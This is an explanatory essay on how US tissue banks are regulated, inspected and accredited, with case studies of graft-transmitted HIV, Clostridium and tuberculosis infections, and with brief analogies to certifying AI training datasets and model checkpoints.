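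Testing only ten grafts is also imprecise. If the test dose left one graft in five contaminated, twice the intended rate, a batch would still pass about 38% of the time. Confidence in the final dose comes largely from the standard's assumptions about how microbes respond to radiation, and from the wide margin between the test dose and 25 kilograys.

A bank can't simply add more radiation to be safe. *Dose-dependent effects of gamma radiation sterilization on the collagen matrix* reports that the traditional dose of 25 to 35 kilograys makes bone less resistant to fracture, and that researchers have explored doses of 15 to 25 instead. Cleaner tissue may need even less, so careful handling early on reduces the damage from sterilization. In *Validating a low dose gamma irradiation process for sterilizing allografts*, researchers gave 300 grafts doses of one to five kilograys, used the results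 to calculate a test dose of 1.27, and checked it on another 100 grafts. They concluded that 9.2 kilograys was enough to reduce the chance of a microbe surviving on a graft to one in a million.

### What "sterile" means on a label

FDA does not require tissue to be sterile, but it recommends aseptic technique, meaning methods that keep microbes out. Some tissue would not survive sterilisation. AATB gives banks two labels, "aseptically processed" and "sterile", and generally expects "sterile" to mean that the bank sterilised the graft in its final package. Lambert, Hansen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sterility Assurance Across-Sectors* that sterilising in the final package is safer because it kills microbes that got in during assembly, whereas aseptic handling depends on none getting in.

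A surgeon can't tell from the word "sterile" how likely a product is to be contaminated. A US standard allows a higher chance of contamination, up to one in a thousand, for products that the usual process would damage, and these can still be labeled sterile. AATB does not require the figure on the label and considers it unnecessary for the user. That seems wrong when one "sterile" product may be a thousand times more likely to be contaminated than another. A dataset certificate should state the chance that the dataset is contaminated.

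The label also gives little assurance that tissue is free of viruses. The usual sterility calculation covers bacteria and fungi, and many viruses resist radiation, so the *General guidelines for tissue processing* require separate data for any claim about viruses. Even for sterilised tissue, protection against HIV and hepatitis depends heavily on donor screening and testing.

### Release

Section 1271.265 requires the bank to review a tissue's manufacturing and tracking records before sending it to a hospital. A responsible person must document and date the decision that the tissue meets the release criteria. The bank may not release tissue that is contaminated or in quarantine. It also may not release tissue from an ineligible or unassessed donor, except in cases such as urgent medical need.

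Staff sometimes have to depart from a procedure. In one of FDA's examples, a recovery team is missing its usual disinfectant and cleans the table with another. The team must record and justify the change at the time. The tissue can be distributed only if a responsible person decides that the substitute did not increase the risk of infection.

The review is only as reliable as the records, so staff must make them as they do the work, and each record must identify who did the work and when. FDA recommends getting records directly from whoever created them, for example, test results from the laboratory. It also lets a bank destroy a paper record after scanning it, but the bank must keep the paper if someone retyped the contents, because retyping can introduce errors. Similarly, in a dataset's provenance file, a supplier's summary of a licence would be weaker evidence than the licence itself.

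### Tracking to the hospital door

The regulation requires a distinct identification code on each graft's container that lets the bank trace tissue from the donor to whoever received it and back. A second establishment that gives the graft a new code must have a procedure for linking the new code to the old one. When a bank learns of possible contamination, its procedures must provide for telling other establishments known to have recovered tissue from the same donor or worked on the same graft.

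A tissue bank must keep records for at least ten years after a surgeon uses the graft. If the bank doesn't know the date of use, the ten years run from the graft's distribution, disposal or expiry, whichever is latest. If a graft spends four years in a freezer, the bank must therefore keep its records for at least 14 years after it enters storage.

For dura mater, the bank must also keep donor specimens in case a laboratory test for Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease becomes available. FDA recommends keeping them for ten years. Developers could likewise keep an exact copy of each dataset or checkpoint to retest when better methods appear.

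The legal duty to track a graft can end before the graft reaches the patient. The bank must track it to the "consignee", usually a hospital. But the exemption for hospitals that only store tissue for their own patients, section 1271.15(d) in eCFR, also covers tracking, so Part 1271 does not require these hospitals to take part in the bank's tracking system, though the bank must tell them about it in writing. FDA says only that the hospital "should" record the code in the patient's file and report back on what happened to the graft. It suggests that banks supply addressed envelopes and send reminders.

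If a bank gets no reply, it knows which hospital received the graft but not which patient, so finding the patient depends on the hospital's own records. The hospital loses its exemption if it sends tissue to another facility, because it then counts as a distributor and must register. The federal rule therefore covers transfers between hospitals but can fail to cover a graft's movement from the storeroom to the operating room within one hospital.

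### Reporting infections and mistakes

When a bank learns of a serious infection that its tissue may have caused, it must report the case to the FDA within 15 calendar days. An infection counts as serious if it is fatal or life-threatening, causes permanent damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment. The bank must send any new information within 15 calendar days of receiving it.

The threshold for reporting a suspected infection is low. FDA describes a patient whose knee becomes infected with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, after a tendon graft. Cultures taken before processing had grown MRSA, but those taken afterwards were negative and the validation records looked sound. The bank must still report the case because there is a reasonable possibility that the tendon caused the infection. Banks do not need to report a graft that fails for reasons other than infection, which fits the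 law's narrow purpose.

Banks must also report certain mistakes and unexpected events, called deviations, even if no patient has become ill. A bank has 45 days from discovery to report a deviation if it has already distributed the tissue, the problem relates to one of the core requirements for preventing infection, and the problem happened at the bank or its contractor. For example, a bank that found it had shipped bone without reviewing a culture result would have to describe what went wrong and what it had done about it, including any recall.

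These deadlines apply to nonreproductive tissue in the lighter tier. Tissue regulated as a drug, device or biological product has separate reporting rules. Both periods begin only when the bank learns of the problem, so if a surgeon blames an infection on the operating room and never contacts the bank, the 15 days do not begin.

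## Who checks the tissue banks?

A tissue bank screens its donors, validates its processes, approves its own grafts and must periodically audit itself. Outsiders check this work in several ways, which are easy to confuse. Neither FDA registration nor AATB accreditation means that an inspector has approved a bank's grafts, though a surgeon who reads that a bank has both might assume so.

| Check | Who does it | When | What it establishes |
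|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The bank, by filing a form with the FDA | Within five days of starting work, then every December | That the bank exists, and what it handles |
| FDA inspection | FDA inspectors | Whenever the agency chooses | Whether they found violations on that visit |
| FDA order | The FDA | When it has reasonable grounds to suspect infected tissue or unsafe violations | That someone must hold, recall or destroy tissue, or stop work |
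| Accreditation | AATB, through contract inspectors | Usually every three years | That the bank's general operation met AATB's requirements at the time |
| Contractor vetting | The bank that hires the contractor | Before signing, and again if doubts arise | That the contractor follows the rules for its step |

### Registration

The FDA gives each registered location a permanent number, and anyone can search the registrations online. Under 21 CFR 1271.27(b), the agency's acceptance of a registration form does not mean it has found that the establishment complies with the rules.

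The bank also states on the form whether each product meets the four conditions for the lighter regulatory tier. The FDA's acceptance of the form doesn't confirm that classification, so a bank can put a product in the wrong tier and sell it for years before the agency objects. A register of data suppliers would have the same weakness if suppliers classified their own datasets, but it would still give investigators a list of suppliers to contact.

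### FDA inspections

The FDA may inspect any site that handles lighter-tier tissue at any reasonable time, with or without notice. Inspectors can question staff, take samples and copy any record the rules require. The regulation sets no minimum frequency for inspections.

From fiscal 2014 to 2018, the FDA conducted about 600 to 650 inspections a year, averaging roughly 35 hours each, according to *FDA publishes Inspection Report for Cells, Tissues and Cell Products*. The number fell to 159 in 2021, during the pandemic, and had recovered only to 379 in 2022, the last year in the FDA's *Human Cells, Tissues, and Cellular and Tissue-Based Products (HCT/P) Inspection Information*. At the 2022 pace, inspectors would visit each of the roughly 2,400 registered establishments about every six years, compared with every four at the 2018 pace. These are averages, and the FDA can visit some sites more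 often than others.

Of the 379 inspections in 2022, 295 (78%) ended with no action indicated, which includes cases where inspectors found problems too minor to pursue. In another 73, inspectors found objectionable conditions that the FDA left the establishment to correct voluntarily. In the remaining 11, they found conditions serious enough that they recommended regulatory action.

The agency also publishes a yearly spreadsheet of what its inspectors cite, with a separate sheet for human tissue, according to FDA's *Inspection Observations*. Four inspections from June and July 2025, listed by RegDataLab, which republishes FDA data, show the kinds of faults inspectors cite, though not which are most common. In Richardson, Texas, inspectors cited storage temperatures, checks on arriving tissue and the ten-year rule for keeping records. In Granbury, Texas, they cited the ten-year rule and poor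 follow-up of corrective actions. They cited process controls and validation in New Orleans, and temperature limits and the approval of procedures in Pensacola, Florida. The FDA left all four establishments to correct the problems voluntarily.

These citations concern the controls and records that are supposed to show that grafts are free of infection. They don't mean that any graft was infected. Inspectors of a data supplier would probably also find mostly missing records and unapproved procedures, and only occasionally a poisoned file.

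### Letters, orders and fines

When inspectors find objectionable conditions, they can list them on a Form 483 and leave it with the bank. The FDA often then sends a letter. It uses warning letters for significant violations related to disease transmission when it can reasonably expect the firm to correct them promptly.

The FDA's biologics centre, which oversees tissue, issued 25 warning letters in fiscal 2025, according to RAPS's *CBER official stresses importance of preapproval*. About 60% went to makers of unapproved regenerative products, such as those made from umbilical cords or fat. The other ten or so covered everything else the centre regulates, including vaccines and blood, so few banks can have received one for poor donor screening or handling.

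If the FDA has reasonable grounds to believe that tissue is dangerously infected, or that a bank's violations leave patients without adequate protection against infection, it can act under section 1271.440:

- Recall or destruction. The FDA can order the distributor to recall or destroy the tissue, ordinarily within five working days. Anyone else who has the tissue must hold on to it in the meantime.
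- Seizure. The agency can take the tissue and destroy it.
- Cessation. The FDA can order a bank to stop work. The order takes effect immediately if there is a danger to health. Otherwise it takes effect after five working days or, if the bank asks for a hearing, after the decision, whichever is later. The bank then needs written permission to resume.

The bank has five working days to request a hearing, and a request puts any destruction on hold. The FDA can't use these powers to destroy reproductive tissue.

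The FDA can act against a company because its manufacturing conditions were inadequate, without showing that any particular graft is infected. It did this in 2006 when it shut down Biomedical Tissue Services, a recovery company that had falsified donor records. A certifier of datasets would need the same freedom to withdraw a certificate when a supplier's records prove unreliable, because it would often be unable to act if it had to find the poisoned examples first.

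The FDA cannot impose civil fines for breaking the donor-eligibility and handling rules. A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Shandra Eisenga Human Cell and Tissue Product Safety Act*, would allow fines of up to $20,000 per violation, another $20,000 for each day it continued after written notice, and the retail value of the tissue, to a maximum of $10 million per proceeding. The FDA would also have to publish yearly counts of registrations and inspections, with a comparison to blood establishments. The House passed the bill in June 2025. Senators Peters and Marshall introduced a Senate version (2026) a year later, and it went to committee.

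### How AATB accredits a bank

Private accreditation is older than the federal rules. AATB published its first standards in 1984 and has accredited tissue banks since 1986, about 15 years before the FDA's registration rule. The current edition of the standards, the 15th, took effect in January 2025.

Federal law doesn't require accreditation. Several states refer to AATB's standards, accreditation or staff certification in their statutes or regulations, according to AATB's *Standards for Tissue Banking*. The association doesn't name the states there or say whether any require tissue banks to be accredited to operate.

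AATB's *Accreditation Policies* (2024) require a new applicant to have followed the standards for at least six months and to have done enough real work for an inspector to examine, since AATB does not accept mock records. The bank can't choose which of its activities to have accredited. Inspectors under contract to AATB visit in person, normally within 90 days of the application, and must have access to all relevant rooms, records and staff.

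AATB removes the bank's identity from the inspection report and sends the report to the Accreditation Committee, which decides by majority vote. Members with a potential conflict of interest may not vote. Blinding should reduce favouritism, but there are little more than 120 accredited banks, so a member may sometimes guess which one a report describes.

If the bank can correct the faults on paper and they pose no apparent hazard to health, it has 30 days to document the corrections. For more serious faults, it must also pass an on-site reinspection, and it gets only one. The committee can deny or withdraw accreditation for significant violations without offering a chance to correct them.

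AATB can also suspend a bank for up to 90 days, and then extend the suspension by up to a year. A bank can lose its accreditation for falsifying documents, failing to cooperate with an inspection or not paying its annual fee. It can also lose it for failing to tell AATB within 15 days about certain events, such as a Form 483, a recall or a suspected infection from its tissue. Accreditation generally lasts three years, and AATB may inspect at any point during that time, with or without notice.

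Banks pay for all this through a non-refundable application fee, an annual fee and inspection charges. Until February 2025, AATB also charged $3,000 for each satellite site in the routine three-year cycle (AATB, 2025).

Under the policies, a separate charter sets the committee's membership. AATB describes the members as experts in quality systems and regulatory compliance, and lists the chance to join its councils and committees as a benefit for employees of accredited banks. The policies reserve no seat for a surgeon, a patient or a public official.

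A hospital learns very little from the process. AATB alerts the authorities if it knows of an actual or potential health hazard, but otherwise it keeps inspection findings confidential. It removes suspended banks from its online list, so a hospital searching the list can't tell a suspended bank from one that never applied. A dataset certifier should publish its suspensions and the reasons for them, because a deployer may already be running a model trained on the data.

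According to AATB, accreditation indicates that a bank's general operation and procedures met the requirements at the time of review, but it does not guarantee that the bank followed them before or since.

### Vetting a contractor

Under section 1271.150(c), a bank's duty to vet its contractors continues after it signs the contract. If the bank later learns of signs that a contractor is breaking the rules, it must take reasonable steps to bring the contractor into compliance. If it determines that the contractor is not complying, it must end the contract.

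The contractor remains responsible for its own step, but the bank must keep a list for FDA inspectors of its contractors and their responsibilities. Even sperm and egg banks, which are exempt from most of the handling rules, must vet their contractors.

AATB can also inspect an unaccredited business that recovers tissue for an accredited bank. If the business refuses the inspection or won't meet the standards, the bank must stop working with it or risk losing accreditation.

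The federal duty covers work done for the bank, but not a hospital's purchase of a finished graft. If an AI rule copied it word for word, a developer would have to vet a firm it hired to write training examples, but a company that downloaded a finished checkpoint would have no such duty. Since many deployers get their models that way, an AI version should cover acquiring finished data and weights as well as hiring contractors.

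### An accreditor that lobbies for its members

AATB accredits tissue banks, sets the standards they must meet and lobbies on their behalf. On 1 January 2026 it changed from a charitable nonprofit to a trade association, which it said would give the industry a stronger voice (AATB, 2026). In a 2024 planning exercise, AATB had identified a need to strengthen "advocacy, policy, and industry promotion" (AATB, 2025). Standards and accreditation moved to the trade association, while research grants stayed with the old charity, now called the AATB Foundation.

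The roles also overlap among the staff. AATB's *Learning Center* shows that one officer directs both accreditation and regulatory affairs. Under the 2024 policies, a bank that appeals the loss of its accreditation goes before a panel with five voting members, all from within the association. Four are AATB staff, including the director of government and regulatory affairs, and the fifth chairs the committee that made the original decision.

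The dispute over sepsis screening shows how these roles can conflict. In August 2025 the FDA inspected an accredited bank and issued a Form 483 about how it screened donors for sepsis. AATB told its members that the FDA's reading of its own 2007 guidance would make significantly fewer donors eligible. It said it was working with outside lawyers on legal, regulatory and legislative options, and invited members to a day of lobbying in Washington in February 2026. The representatives' May 2026 letter to the FDA cited AATB's own study.

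AATB may well be right about sepsis, but an AATB inspector who found the same practice at another bank would be reporting to an organisation that was publicly defending it.

AATB had also objected to the FDA's tuberculosis and sepsis guidance in a statement to the White House budget office in April 2025, shortly before the agency withdrew both documents and reissued them as drafts. The statement's influence is unclear because the FDA had received other comments too. The drafts remained largely consistent with the withdrawn versions, according to AABB's *FDA Withdraws Previously Issued Final Guidances on Tuberculosis and Sepsis* (2025), so the industry mainly gained time.

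The best defence of the arrangement is that AATB can act faster than the FDA. During the second outbreak, AATB issued interim tuberculosis criteria on 7 August 2023 and made them binding on accredited banks from 4 September (AATB, 2024). The FDA's first guidance came 16 months after that.

The criteria also reduced the members' supply of donors. They excluded people with recent exposure to tuberculosis, people on dialysis for chronic kidney failure, organ recipients and anyone over 65, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *After 2 tuberculosis outbreaks, tissue bank group curbs donor eligibility*. An association that only protected its members' supply would probably not have adopted them. But two outbreaks linked to one company had given the whole industry a reason to restore confidence. AATB had no such incentive on sepsis, and it opposed the stricter rule there.

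Ebola is a weaker example of speed. The FDA published its voluntary considerations first, in July 2026, and AATB drew on them for *Bulletin 26-2* (2026). The bulletin requires accredited banks to start asking about diagnosis, travel and contact with infected people by 23 November, six months after the CDC alerted doctors to the outbreak. Banks must reject a donor with evidence of Ebola infection, but AATB only encourages them to reject one who may have been exposed in the previous eight weeks. AATB's advantage here was that it could make the questions compulsory, which the FDA had chosen not to do.

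AATB can act quickly because it can change its standards by bulletin, and a certifier could have that power without lobbying for the businesses it certifies. An AI certifier would be safer if it did no lobbying and had deployers on its committee and outsiders on its appeal panel. Suppliers could still pay the fees, as tissue banks do and as clients of AI auditors often do, but the certifier would then still have a financial reason to keep suppliers happy.

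A private body's rules also apply only to those who join. AATB's tuberculosis criteria took effect at its accredited banks within a month, but other registered establishments that recovered or processed tissue did not have to follow them.

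## How well has the tissue system worked?

US surgeons implant donated tissue millions of times a year, and investigators have traced few serious infections to it. Five investigations provide the best evidence of where the system fails, the first involving a donor who died in 1985.

### An HIV infection too recent to detect

The donor, a 22-year-old man, died 32 hours after he was shot. Routine testing of donors for HIV antibodies had just begun, and his test was negative. He also had no known risk factors. But he had caught HIV too recently to have produced antibodies, and a laboratory later grew the virus from his stored white blood cells.

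In *Transmission of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Type 1*, Simonds, Holmberg and Hurwitz (1992) traced 58 organs and tissues from one donor. Hospitals could account for 52 of them. The researchers identified 48 recipients, 41 of whom were tested for HIV.

| What the recipient received | Tested | Infected |
|---|---|---|
| Organ | 4 | 4 |
| Unprocessed fresh-frozen bone | 3 | 3 |
| Bone treated with ethanol | 25 | 0 |
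| Freeze-dried soft tissue | 3 | 0 |
| Dura mater treated with gamma radiation | 3 | 0 |
| Cornea | 2 | 0 |
| Fresh-frozen bone with the marrow removed | 1 | 0 |

Screening and testing had both failed, which left processing as the only protection. Processing seems to have worked for the ethanol-treated bone. If the true risk from that bone had been above about 11%, the chance of 25 negative results would have been less than 5%. The other groups are too small to show much. Three negative results for dura mater are compatible with a risk as high as 60%. Corneas have no blood vessels, so they might have been safe without treatment.

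Antibody testing appears to have prevented many infections. *HIV transmission by organ and tissue transplantation* lists 75 cases, most of them from kidneys. In all but 14, the transplant took place before routine testing began. Donor interviews probably improved over the same years, so testing may not be the only reason for the drop in cases.

Testing continued to miss some infected donors. In 2002, doctors found that hepatitis C from one donor had infected three organ recipients and probably six tissue recipients. Jesse Goodman, who then ran the FDA's biologics centre, described the case to a congressional committee in 2003.

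### Bacteria that survived an antibiotic soak

On 7 November 2001, surgeons in Minnesota repaired a 23-year-old man's knee with bone and cartilage from a dead donor. He died four days later, and cultures of his blood grew *Clostridium sordellii*, a bacterium that forms tough spores. The graft came from CryoLife, a tissue processor in Georgia.

CDC's *Allograft-Associated Bacterial Infections* reports that the donor's body had gone 19 hours without refrigeration and that bacteria from the bowel had probably spread through the blood into the tissue. CryoLife soaked the grafts in antibiotics, then cultured small companion pieces that had gone through the same soak, and the cultures were negative. CDC later tested 19 unused tissues from the donor and found the bacterium in two of them.

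CDC says the false result may have occurred because leftover antibiotic stopped the bacteria from growing in the laboratory, or because the small pieces were not representative of the grafts. The soak could not kill spores in any case, and CryoLife did not sterilise the grafts afterwards. Both the processing and the test meant to check it therefore failed.

*Clostridium infections associated with musculoskeletal-tissue allografts* (Kainer, Linden and colleagues, 2004) identified 14 laboratory-confirmed *Clostridium* infections within a year of surgery, from January 1998 to March 2002. All 14 patients had received tissue from the same bank. The infection rate among patients who received that bank's tendons, cartilage and similar tissue was 0.12%, or about one in 830. For femoral condyles, the rounded ends of the thigh bone, it was 0.36%, or about one in 280.

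According to *Clostridium sordellii*, an incident record in the Notify Library, other sources supplied more grafts than CryoLife, but their recipients had no reported infections. This is good evidence that a bank's methods affect the risk. The contrast may be less stark, because CDC's earlier count of 13 *Clostridium* cases included two patients whose tissue came from other processors. Publicity about CryoLife may also have made doctors more likely to report infections from its grafts.

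CryoLife was slow to change its methods. CDC sent it recommendations in January 2002, but an FDA inspection that spring found that it had not carried them out. FDA sent a warning letter in June. On 13 August, nine months after the patient's death, FDA issued its *Order for Retention, Recall, and/or Destruction* (2002), which led to the recall of 7,913 products. In the order, FDA faulted the company for having had no validated process to prevent contamination since at least October 2001. In February 2003, an inspector found that the company still had not retrieved some grafts known to be associated with infections, according to FDA (2003).

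The case also changed the rules for other banks. In March 2002 the FDA issued guidance on validating tissue processing, and the 2004 handling rule included validation. Goodman reported that tissue inspections rose from 132 in fiscal 2001 to 165 in 2002. Recalls in the most serious class rose from one in fiscal 2000 to ten in 2002. These figures show that enforcement increased, but not whether infections fell.

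### False donor records

On 29 September 2005 a tissue processor told the FDA that it had found inaccuracies in donor records from Biomedical Tissue Services, a New Jersey firm that recovered tissue from bodies in funeral homes. By then, processors had distributed about 25,000 products made from the firm's tissue to all 50 states and abroad, according to CDC's *Investigation into Recalled Human Tissue for Transplantation*. The shipments began in June 2002. Five processors recalled the products that autumn.

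FDA's *Order to Cease Manufacturing and to Retain HCT/Ps* (2006) compares the firm's records with death certificates issued by the states. The firm recorded one donor as a 44-year-old killed in a car crash, and its file included a drawing of his skull fractures. According to the state, he was 48 and died at home of heart failure. The firm's certificate for another donor listed the cause of death as heart disease, while the state's listed sepsis and shock. The order lists eight donors with false death certificates.

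In March 2006 the FDA found that some of the blood samples had not come from the donors, so negative tests on those samples gave no information about the tissue. The processors had disinfected the grafts, which reduced the risk, but both the screening and the testing behind the donor-eligibility decision had relied on false evidence.

Nobody could establish how many recipients the firm had harmed. Some tested positive for HIV, hepatitis or syphilis, but among any 1,000 Americans at the time, CDC would have expected about five with current or past HIV infection, 18 with hepatitis C and 49 with hepatitis B. To trace a recipient's infection, investigators would normally check the donor's records and blood, but the fraud had left inaccurate records and, in some cases, no properly linked blood samples.

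In August 2006 the FDA issued a similar order to a second recovery firm, Donor Referral Services in North Carolina, after finding serious violations in all eight donor files it reviewed. One file recorded no signs of intravenous drug use, although the state's death certificate listed drug use of that kind as a contributing condition.

The agency then inspected all 153 US firms that recovered bone, tendon and similar tissue. It had found no other major inaccuracies by the time FDA's *Human Tissue Task Force 2007 Report* (2007) appeared. Fraud on this scale was therefore probably unusual, but the inspections took place after the first case had become a national scandal, so a dishonest firm would have had time to alter its records.

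The task force recommended that banks review original donor records where possible. It also recommended inspections every two years for high-risk establishments and every three for the rest, at least twice as often as the FDA inspected them on average in 2022.

### Tuberculosis in 2021

The donor in the first tuberculosis outbreak was an 80-year-old man. He had lived in a country where the disease is fairly common and often travelled there, according to Greenwald and colleagues. He had signs of tuberculosis in hospital, but his doctors attributed them to other conditions.

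Aziyo Biologics turned the donor's bone into 154 units of a product containing live cells, which sterilisation would kill. There was therefore no strong process after donor screening to catch the infection it had missed. Schwartz, Hernandez-Romieu and colleagues (2022), in *Nationwide tuberculosis outbreak in the USA linked to a bone graft product*, traced the units to 37 hospitals and surgical centres in 20 states. Surgeons implanted 136 of them in 113 patients, 87 of whom (77%) had laboratory or imaging evidence of tuberculosis. Eight recipients died, three of them from tuberculosis. The other 105 all started treatment, at a median of 69 days after surgery.

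Many of the patients became seriously ill before anyone knew the cause. Li, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Tuberculosis Outbreak Linked to a Contaminated Bone Graft Product*, studied 23 recipients at one Delaware hospital. Nineteen developed symptoms, at a median of 19 days after surgery. Sixteen had to return to hospital and 12 needed further operations. The infection also spread to 73 healthcare workers, though none developed active disease, according to *Dozens of Healthcare Workers Infected in Bone Graft TB Outbreak* (2022).

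### The wrong lot in Colorado

Investigators accounted for all 154 units from the infected donor, unlike in earlier tissue investigations, but one of the records was probably wrong.

A Colorado hospital had received three of the units and recorded implanting them in two patients. In November 2021 a third patient there turned out to have spinal tuberculosis, with a strain genetically identical to the outbreak strain. According to the hospital's records, this patient had received the same product from a different donor.

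Marshall, Free and colleagues (2023), in *Incomplete tissue product tracing during an investigation of a tissue-derived tuberculosis outbreak*, considered five explanations:

- The second donor also had tuberculosis. This is very unlikely, because he or she had no signs of it, cultures of five unused units were negative, and no other patient who received only that donor's bone fell ill with the disease.
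- The manufacturer mixed up or cross-contaminated the two lots. It had finished packaging the second donor's bone three days before it began processing the infected donor's, and different staff did the work.
- The infection passed between patients or through surgical instruments. The investigators found debris in some instruments after sterilisation, but they ruled out direct spread between patients. Two of the five other patients exposed to the same instruments had tests, and both were negative.
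- A laboratory contaminated the specimen. The laboratories involved had handled no other specimens from the outbreak.
- The hospital switched the products. It had stored both lots at the same time, and its staff disagreed about whether an unopened box could go back into the freezer after leaving it.

The researchers could not prove a switch, but it is the most plausible explanation. The hospital had detailed tracking policies and commercial tracking software, but its staff scanned a barcode on the box, and the vial inside had none. One patient probably took tuberculosis drugs for months without having received the infected bone, while the patient who did receive it went untreated until the disease appeared.

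The second donor's lot was also harder to trace. Of its 155 units, six were never found. Another was implanted at a different facility from the one that had received it, and nobody could say who had moved it. In 2015, federal advisers had recommended a standard identification code and tracking of tissue to the patient, but by 2023 no national system provided either. A dataset record could fail in the same way if it identified the download but not the exact files used in training.

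### A second outbreak from the same company

After 2021, Aziyo voluntarily began screening its live-cell bone for tuberculosis with a nucleic acid test, which copies a stretch of the bacterium's DNA until there is enough to detect. The lot behind the 2023 outbreak had tested negative before release, as Aziyo Biologics (2023) said when it recalled the product.

Culture, the slower but more sensitive method, gives living bacteria time to multiply. Tuberculosis usually appears after 14 to 21 days, but when government scientists cultured leftover bone from the 2023 lot, the bacterium appeared on day 40.

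Wortham and colleagues suggest that the bone contained very few bacteria, which could explain the negative first test, the slow culture and the smaller share of recipients who became ill. In 2021, by contrast, Schwartz and colleagues found the bacterium in all eight unused units they tested, so the new test might have detected that first contaminated lot, although it missed the second.

Culture can also give a false negative because the sample happens to contain no bacteria. Suppose that bone contains an average of one bacterium per gram, scattered at random, and a laboratory tests one gram. The chance that the sample contains none is e⁻¹, or about 37%, and even a perfect test would then miss the contamination. Testing five grams taken from different units would reduce that chance to less than 1%.

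The company could have waited for culture results. Its product was frozen and had a shelf life of months or years, so an eight-week hold would have added expense and taken up storage space without spoiling the tissue. Wortham and colleagues recommend that banks strongly consider culture testing before distribution.

Of the 36 patients who received the bone, five had laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis by December 2023. At least ten others had compatible symptoms. Of the 34 patients with blood test results for tuberculosis infection, 27 tested positive.

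Screening had also failed again. Wortham and colleagues write that both donors had evidence of sepsis during their final hospital stay, which should have made them ineligible. Neither had a documented tuberculosis test. The second donor's chest X-ray showed a nodule and other changes consistent with tuberculosis but that could have had other causes.

The problem was in the company's written procedure, which did not require staff to reject donors with sepsis, according to FDA's *Berkeley Biologics, LLC, previously operating as Elutia, Inc* (2024), a warning letter to the business under its new name. FDA and CDC investigators had reviewed donor screening after the first outbreak, yet the procedure still had this gap two years later. Even the company's revised version did not exclude every donor with a sepsis diagnosis.

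The FDA found problems in the laboratory too. The company froze samples before testing them for sterility, which can kill microbes and hide contamination. It also treated its process as validated even though some donor batches failed the criteria. The agency concluded that three of the company's bone products belonged in the heavier regulatory tier, so the company had been selling them without the required approval.

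Rejecting donors with sepsis would have prevented both outbreaks, which is a strong argument for enforcing the existing rule.

### How quickly each outbreak came to light

Greenwald and colleagues write that the 2023 outbreak came to light sooner after distribution than the 2021 outbreak did. But if the time is counted from the first shipment, the 2021 outbreak came to light sooner.

| | 2021 | 2023 |
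|---|---|---|
| Shipping dates | 1 March to 2 April | 27 February to 20 June |
| First report to health authorities | 25 May | 7 July |
| Time from first shipment to that report | 85 days | 130 days |
| Patients in the first report | 7 | 1 |
| Time from that report to recall or quarantine | 8 days | 4 days |
| Patients who received the bone | 113 | 36 |
| Units still at the company | 0 | 53 |

The dates are not perfectly comparable, because in the 2021 report a hospital notified its state health department, while in the 2023 report a state notified CDC. The first shipment is also an imperfect starting point, since a unit may sit in a hospital freezer for weeks. The first patient reported in 2023 fell ill five weeks after surgery.

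Doctors did recognise the second outbreak from fewer cases than the first. In 2021 the authorities heard about the first outbreak only after seven patients at one hospital had developed tuberculosis. In 2023 doctors in two states each saw one patient, remembered the earlier outbreak and asked for an investigation. Within a week of the first report, health departments had confirmed all 36 recipients.

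But slower distribution also mattered. In 2021 the company shipped the entire lot in about a month, before most patients had symptoms. In 2023 it had shipped only 50 of 103 units after almost four months. If it had shipped them as quickly as in 2021, none would have been left to quarantine. An AI supplier could get a similar benefit by releasing a new checkpoint to a few deployers first.

Doctors were the first to report both outbreaks. A patient's death exposed the CryoLife contamination, and a customer exposed Biomedical Tissue Services. Neither a routine FDA inspection nor an accreditation visit found the problem first in any of these four cases.

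### What rate of harm the cases imply

At 2.5 million transplants a year, US surgeons would have performed about 7.5 million from 2021 to 2023. The two tuberculosis outbreaks exposed 149 recipients, or about one per 50,000 transplants. There were five recorded deaths from tuberculosis, or about one per 1.5 million transplants.

These averages are reassuring for most patients, but the risk differs greatly between products. Greenwald and colleagues report that minimally processed tissue transmits infection more often than highly processed tissue. Bone with live cells is only part of the total. About three in four patients who received a graft from the infected 2021 lot developed evidence of tuberculosis.

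The averages are also lower bounds on harm from tissue, because they cover only one disease and the United States relies on passive reporting, in which authorities wait for reports of cases instead of following up with recipients. A doctor must first suspect the graft, which is easier when a healthy patient develops tuberculosis in the spine than when a patient has an ordinary wound infection. A surgeon would probably blame the wound infection on the operation.

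Events in 2001 and 2002 show how much the number of reported infections depends on whether anyone is looking for them. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Oversight of Tissue Banking* (January 2001) stated that nobody had identified a new case of disease transmission through tissue since the FDA's first rule in 1993. After the Minnesota death that November, CDC asked doctors and regulators to report infections. It had received 26 reports by March 2002 and 54 by July.

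CDC also left out infections involving only *Staphylococcus* unless further evidence pointed to the graft as the source. This kept ordinary surgical infections out of the count, but it may have excluded some that grafts caused.

A hospital's own records can't fill the gap. In *Infection not associated with use of human musculoskeletal tissue allografts*, Eastlack, Kesman and colleagues compared one hospital's *Clostridium* cases since 1990 with its graft records and found no association between the infections and the grafts. But even at CryoLife's rate of 0.12%, a hospital would expect only one case in about 830 patients.

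At the other extreme, *First Reported Case of Reverse Pott's Disease* cites a 2005 study of a single bone bank with an infection rate of 1.7%. That figure probably includes infections from the surgery itself, so it is a poor estimate of harm from donors. The rate of infection caused by grafts is unknown.

### Whether the rules and accreditation reduce harm

Tuberculosis cases offer some evidence that stricter donor rules help. Around 1970, seven patients in one series developed tuberculosis after receiving donated heart valves, and all seven died. Banks adopted stricter donor criteria in 1981, and Greenwald and colleagues found no further reports of tuberculosis from tissue until 2021. But tuberculosis was also becoming rarer in the United States, and banks had added another antibiotic to their processing, so the improvement can't be credited to the criteria alone.

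AATB's 2023 emergency criteria excluded donors over 65, Becker's Hospital Review reported. That exclusion would have stopped the first of the two recent outbreaks, but AATB wrote the criteria with that outbreak in mind.

The case for accreditation is weaker. No study appears to compare infection rates at accredited and unaccredited tissue banks. In 2001, the HHS Office of Inspector General counted 58 accredited banks and 90 unaccredited ones, and noted that AATB had rejected some applicants. Those rejections show that the standards excluded some banks, but not that people who received tissue from accredited banks had fewer infections.

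The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Time magazine reported in 2002 that CryoLife was not a member of AATB. AATB's standards at the time recommended cultures before and after processing. CryoLife had cultured only after processing, so following the standards might have exposed the contamination. But the standards specified no culture method and did not address leftover antibiotic, so an accredited bank could have had the same false negative after processing.

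Biomedical Tissue Services had never applied for accreditation. Some accredited banks bought its tissue anyway, according to *Recipients of suspect tissue reporting adverse effects*. Neither the CDC's report on the 2023 tuberculosis outbreak nor the FDA's warning letter mentions whether the manufacturer was accredited.

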